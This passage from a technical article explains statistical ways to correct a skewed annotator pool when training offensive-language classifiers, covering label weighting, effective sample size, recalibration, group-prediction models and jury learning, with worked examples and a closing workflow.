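
In the simulation, classifiers trained on the adjusted pool had almost the same MCB for offensive language as those trained on the balanced pool, and this MCB did not grow with β. For hate speech, copying brought no clear improvement across all the tweets, but there were signs of improvement on the contested tweets.

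A developer should calculate the pool share from the number of labels, because someone who labels 500 texts influences the classifier ten times as much as someone who labels 50. The developer also has to copy labels before taking any majority vote. If one of six type A annotators and all three type B annotators flag a post, four of the nine labels are flags and the majority label is "not offensive". After each type B label is copied once, seven of the 12 labels are flags and the majority label is "offensive".

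### When rounding fails

The weights in the simulation happen to come out as whole numbers. But in a pool of 60 type A labels and 40 type B labels, with a population split evenly between the two types, the weights are 0.83 for type A and 1.25 for type B. Both round to 1, so PAIR copies nothing and the pool stays 40% type B.

Multiplying the weights by 1.2 gives 1 and 1.5. Rounding 1.5 up to 2 produces 60 type A labels and 80 type B labels, so type B makes up 57% of the pool. The skew has reversed and is nearly as large as before. Multiplying by 2.4 instead gives exactly 2 and 3, which produces 120 labels of each type but increases the dataset from 100 labels to 240.

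Smaller skews need more copies. A 55:45 pool requires weights of 9 and 11, which turn 100 labels into 990. Weights below 0.5 round to 0, which would delete all of a group's labels unless the developer rescales first. For example, a group that makes up 90% of the pool and 40% of the population has a weight of 0.44.

### Weighting the loss

A developer can avoid both rounding and copying by putting the weights into the training penalty. Each label normally adds one penalty to the total, so a label that appears twice adds the same penalty twice. Multiplying the penalty of a single label by 2 gives the same total. The average penalty becomes:

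(w₁ × penalty₁ + w₂ × penalty₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The score that minimises it is the weighted share of flags, which is 60% for "Whatever you say, boss". The weights can be fractions, so 0.83 and 1.25 need no rounding. Eckman and colleagues name this as an alternative to copying but did not test it.

The two methods can still produce slightly different classifiers, because copies of a label usually fall into different training batches, whereas a weighted label has its full effect in one batch. Copying also adds batches to each pass through the data, so training takes longer. It can also leak training data into the test set if developers divide the data by label, because one copy may end up in each set. Eckman and colleagues avoided this by dividing the data by tweet.

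### What the copies are worth

Copying a label doesn't reveal what another type B person would have said. The survey statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for how many equally weighted answers would give an average as precise as the weighted one:

effective number = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For six labels of weight 1 and three of weight 2, the weights sum to 12 and their squares sum to 6 + 12 = 18. The adjusted pool nominally has 12 labels per tweet, but the effective number is 12² / 18 = 8, one fewer than the nine that people gave.

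That is a modest price. It rises quickly as the pool becomes more skewed:

| Pool (A:B), weighted to 50:50 | Effective number per 100 labels |
|---|---|
| 60:40 | 96 |
| 67:33 | 89 |
| 75:25 | 75 |
| 90:10 | 36 |
| 95:5 | 19 |

*Survey-aware Machine Learning* (Oh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a guide to training models on health surveys, mentions capping the largest weights as a common compromise. This makes the results more stable but leaves a small bias.

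Kish's formula treats every label as independent, but labels from the same person are correlated. If only two of 40 annotators are type B, weighting them up to half the pool gives two people half the influence. Suppose individuals of each type typically differ from their type's average flag rate by 15 percentage points. Chance would then typically shift the weighted pool's flagged share by about 5.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for the unweighted pool. With β at 0.05, the skew itself lowers the share by only 4.5 points, so the correction would slightly increase the total error.

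### Choosing the trait

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter point out that weighting removes a skew only if the developer weights on a trait that affects both who takes part and how they label.

Weighting by gender can fail to correct a skewed pool. Suppose women supply 70% of a pool's labels and men 30%, while the forum's membership is evenly split. The pool's error comes from a different skew, because three-quarters of its women and three-quarters of its men are type A. Both sexes then flag "Whatever you say, boss" 50% of the time, compared with 60% for the members. Weighting women's labels by 0.71 and men's by 1.67 balances the sexes but leaves the average at 50%, still 10 points too low. The weighting also makes 100 labels only as precise as 84 unweighted ones.

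Weighting can even increase the error if the annotators in each group don't resemble the rest of that group in the population. If 60% of both sexes on the forum would flag the post, but only 55% of the women and 45% of the men in the pool do, the unweighted share is 52%. Weighting lowers it to 50% because it gives more influence to the men, who are less typical of their group than the women are of theirs.

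The Wikipedia ratings that Binns and colleagues analysed suggest that a gender skew would seldom be worth correcting. Given the gap they found between men's and women's ratings, correcting a 70:30 pool would change the average by less than one point.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, compared other traits by training models to predict how offensive each annotator would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave each model one fact about the annotator. The average error was 0.87 when that fact was whether the annotator thought toxic posts were a problem, 0.88 for race and 1.0 for gender. A model given only the comment had an error of 0.88, so adding gender apparently made predictions worse. The models given gender, LGBT status, views on technology or social media use had identical scores on all three measures, which suggests that they failed to train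 properly and makes the ranking less informative.

Combining annotators' race, their opinion on toxic posts and the kinds of social media they use lowered the error to 0.79, the same as with a full set of demographic questions. A developer may therefore be able to ask fewer and less personal questions.

### Benchmarks, false answers and privacy

Censuses and national surveys report gender, age and education, but few measure whether people think toxic posts are a problem. Such attitudes predict labels better than those demographic traits, which may be weak predictors. A forum's members may also look nothing like the national population. The forum can ask its annotators and a random sample of its members the same attitude question.

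Weighting by several traits at once also creates many small groups. Two sexes, four age bands and four levels of education make 32 combinations, and a pool of 60 people will probably lack some of them. Weighting can't represent a group that supplied no labels. Statisticians often use raking, which matches the totals for each trait separately and doesn't need people in every combination.

Annotators may also misreport their traits, sometimes to protect their privacy. Suppose a pool has 600 labels from type A annotators and 300 from type B, but the annotators who gave 60 of the type A labels claim to be type B. Weighting the reported groups equally raises the true type B share from 33% to only 42%, about half the increase needed to reach 50%.

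Publishing annotators' traits may compromise their privacy. In the data that Fleisig and colleagues used, more than 91% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to only one annotator, who could be singled out even without a name. Publishing weights instead of traits may not help. If a dataset has only two weights, 0.75 and 1.5, anyone who knows how they were calculated can tell which group each annotator belongs to. Fleisig and colleagues add that in countries where a group faces persecution, its members may be unsafe identifying themselves at all.

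### Other ways to correct the skew

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting labels | Individual labels, annotators' traits and population shares | The trait didn't cause the skew, or a group is missing |
| Recruiting to quotas | Money and access to every group | The people who agree to label are unusual for their group |
| Recalibrating scores | A few hundred labels from a representative sample | The posts are in the wrong order |
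| Predicting each annotator or group | Individual labels, traits and enough labels from each group | Small groups, or people who differ from their group |
| Choosing a jury | The same, with each annotator's labels linked | The chosen jury doesn't match the target population |

Recruiting to quotas means setting the mix in advance and hiring until each group is full. It improves on weighting by collecting new opinions. Adding three new type B labels to each tweet in the two-to-one pool would give 12 labels with an effective sample size of 12. Suvarna and colleagues used a quota to collect equal numbers of labels from members of the targeted group and from outsiders. They recruited 828 annotators through Prolific but covered only eight of the 13 identity groups in their source data, partly because some groups had too few members on the site.

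When a quota is for a small group, many of the people who fill it may also be falsely claiming to belong. If 20 of 1,000 crowdworkers belong to a group and 3% of the others say that they do, 29 of the 49 apparent members are impostors. Even honest recruits may be unusual for their group because, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note, many people have no interest in labelling data for AI. A random sample of the population would solve this in principle, but survey organisations find such samples increasingly difficult to recruit.

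Recalibration leaves the training labels alone and adjusts the finished scores. The developer asks a representative sample of forum members to label some posts, then finds the adjustment that brings the scores into line with their answers. For the five posts whose scores were all 0.1 too low, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of every score is enough:

| Post | True proportion | Original score | Recalibrated score |
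|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| E | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The average is now right, and a threshold of 0.5 flags C, D and E. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the original annotators, so this works even for a dataset with only majority labels. But the adjustment raises every score by the same rule, so it can't change their order. It would not help the classifier with mixed errors, whose average was already correct but which scored an inoffensive post in African American English above a prejudiced one.

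### Predicting each group's labels

Weighting adjusts the mix of annotators before training. Another approach is to train a model to predict how different types of people would label a text, then combine the predictions. Suppose the model predicts that 40% of type A people and 80% of type B people would flag a post. For a forum split evenly between the two types, the combined estimate is 60%. If the forum later learns that 70% of its members are type B, the same predictions give 68%, with no retraining.

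Fleisig and colleagues built a model that takes as input a sentence describing the annotator, followed by the comment. A second model predicts which group the comment targets, so that the system can estimate how members of that group would rate it. Describing the annotators reduced the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69, and the error for the average rating by members of the targeted group from 0.76 to 0.59. The second model is a weak point, since it named exactly the right groups for 58% of the 100 comments checked.

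Some earlier systems gave every annotator a separate output. In *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) argue that this fails on crowdsourced data because each person supplies only about 20 labels. Their model combines all of an annotator's traits and learns to place people with similar labeling patterns close together. On Kennedy and colleagues' data, its F1 for individual labels was 0.725, compared with 0.608 for a model with separate outputs and 0.415 for one trained on majority votes.

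These gaps probably overstate the value of demographic traits. Zhang and Çöltekin did not include a model that learned from individual labels using the text alone. They also split the data by text, so most of the test annotators had appeared in training. If nearly every combination of traits is unique, as in the data Fleisig and colleagues used, a model can use the combination to identify the annotator and learn that person's habits instead of a group's. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that language models trained with demographic details rely more on signals from individual annotators.

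*When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) used a stricter test on the same data, in which no annotator appeared in both the training and test sets. Its model uses demographics mainly when the text alone leaves the prediction uncertain. The model's best AUC was 0.874, compared with 0.871 without demographics. The gain was larger on a smaller dataset of 1,500 comments, where AUC rose from 0.716 to 0.757. Describing the annotator to an untrained language model lowered AUC in five of six trials. Across 1,400 ways of dividing the data, demographics tended to help most when annotators agreed in the training set and disagreed in the test set. A skewed pool whose annotators rarely disagree might meet the first condition, but the benefit also grew with the share of demographic combinations that had appeared in training.

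A developer who wants group opinions could model groups directly, but some combinations of annotator group and target group make up only about 1% of the data. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, give each annotator group and each target group its own component and add the two outputs. With ten groups of each kind, the model needs 20 components instead of 100, and its predictions for rare combinations can draw on data from common ones. The method requires only group membership, and the developer can set how much each group's view counts for each target. It improved predictions for groups on two toxicity datasets.

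*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by their patterns of agreement rather than by demographics. These groups could capture attitudes that no questionnaire covers, but their shares of the population are unknown. To use these groups for correction, the forum would need to have a sample of its members label the same posts, then check which group each member resembles.

All these models predict opinions that nobody has expressed. Xu and Jurgens warn that predictions for groups with few labels may reflect stereotypes. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using the predictions to find texts that need more labels from a community, not to replace its members.

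### Letting the user choose the mix

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let the person using the classifier choose the mix of annotators. The user specifies the make-up of an imaginary jury, for example six women and six men with equal numbers from four racial groups. The system picks matching annotators from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the post and averages the predicted ratings. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports the median result.

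Eighteen moderators of online communities chose juries for a toxicity classifier. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people in the original dataset. These juries changed 14% of the classifier's decisions. The average error in predicting the chosen jurors' own ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for an ordinary classifier.

The 14% figure shows that the choice of jury affects decisions, but not that the new decisions were better, which depends on whether the juries represented the people the moderators served. Giving a group more seats also doesn't add annotators to the dataset. If it contains few non-binary people, increasing their share thirtyfold means relying on the same few people repeatedly, as with large weights. Fleisig and colleagues point out that users may also choose jurors who share their own views. A forum can reduce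 that risk by fixing the seats to match its membership before anyone sees the results.

### Weighting the test

Weights can also change how a developer judges a classifier. If a two-to-one pool labels the test set, about 53% of the labels on "Whatever you say, boss" will be flags, and a classifier that correctly scores it 0.6 will seem to score it too high. Weighting the test labels brings the share of flags back to the target of 60%.

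Oh and colleagues compared weighted training with weighted testing on a United States health survey that deliberately includes too many older people. They trained models to predict who had diabetes, with and without survey weights in the training penalty, and measured AUC both ways:

| Training | AUC, unweighted test | AUC, weighted test |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Weighted | 0.782 | 0.830 |

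Oh and colleagues found that weighting the test raised AUC by 0.027 for the model trained without weights and by 0.048 for the model trained with them. Weighting the training made no difference on the unweighted test and added 0.021 on the weighted one, with overlapping confidence intervals. When they repeated the comparison with cross-validation, which tests a model on several parts of the data in turn, weighted testing again raised AUC by about 0.03, but weighted training lowered it by up to 0.007. They conclude that a team that can make only one change should weight the test.

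Weighted testing gives a better estimate for the population but, unlike weighted training, doesn't change the classifier. The result also comes from one survey, where the weights corrected the mix of patients, not the mix of people judging them. In a skewed annotator pool, the main benefit of weighted training is to reverse a uniform drop in scores, which AUC doesn't measure. Putting weighted testing first still makes sense for a forum, because without a sound test its operators can't tell whether any correction has worked.

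### An order of work for an existing dataset

1. Name the target population and ask about 600 randomly chosen members to label one post each, with the instructions and screen layout that the original annotators used. Include plenty of posts that score near the threshold, because harmless posts will hide a skew.
2. Set half of these labels aside for the final test. Compare the other half with the classifier's scores on the same posts, overall and for the two or three kinds of text where mistakes matter most. With 300 labels, a gap of less than about six points could be chance.
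3. If the scores are too low by a similar amount on every kind of text, recalibrate them. This is the cheapest correction and needs no personal data.
4. If the gaps differ between kinds of text, look for a trait that separates annotators who flag more from those who flag less on the same texts, and check whether its share in the pool differs from its share among members. If it does, retrain with weights in the penalty, after calculating the effective number of both labels and people.
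5. If the dataset has no individual labels or traits, or hardly anyone from an important group, pay for new labels from the missing people, starting with the texts on which annotators disagree.
6. Test the old and corrected classifiers on the labels set aside in step 2, and keep the old one if the correction makes no clear difference.
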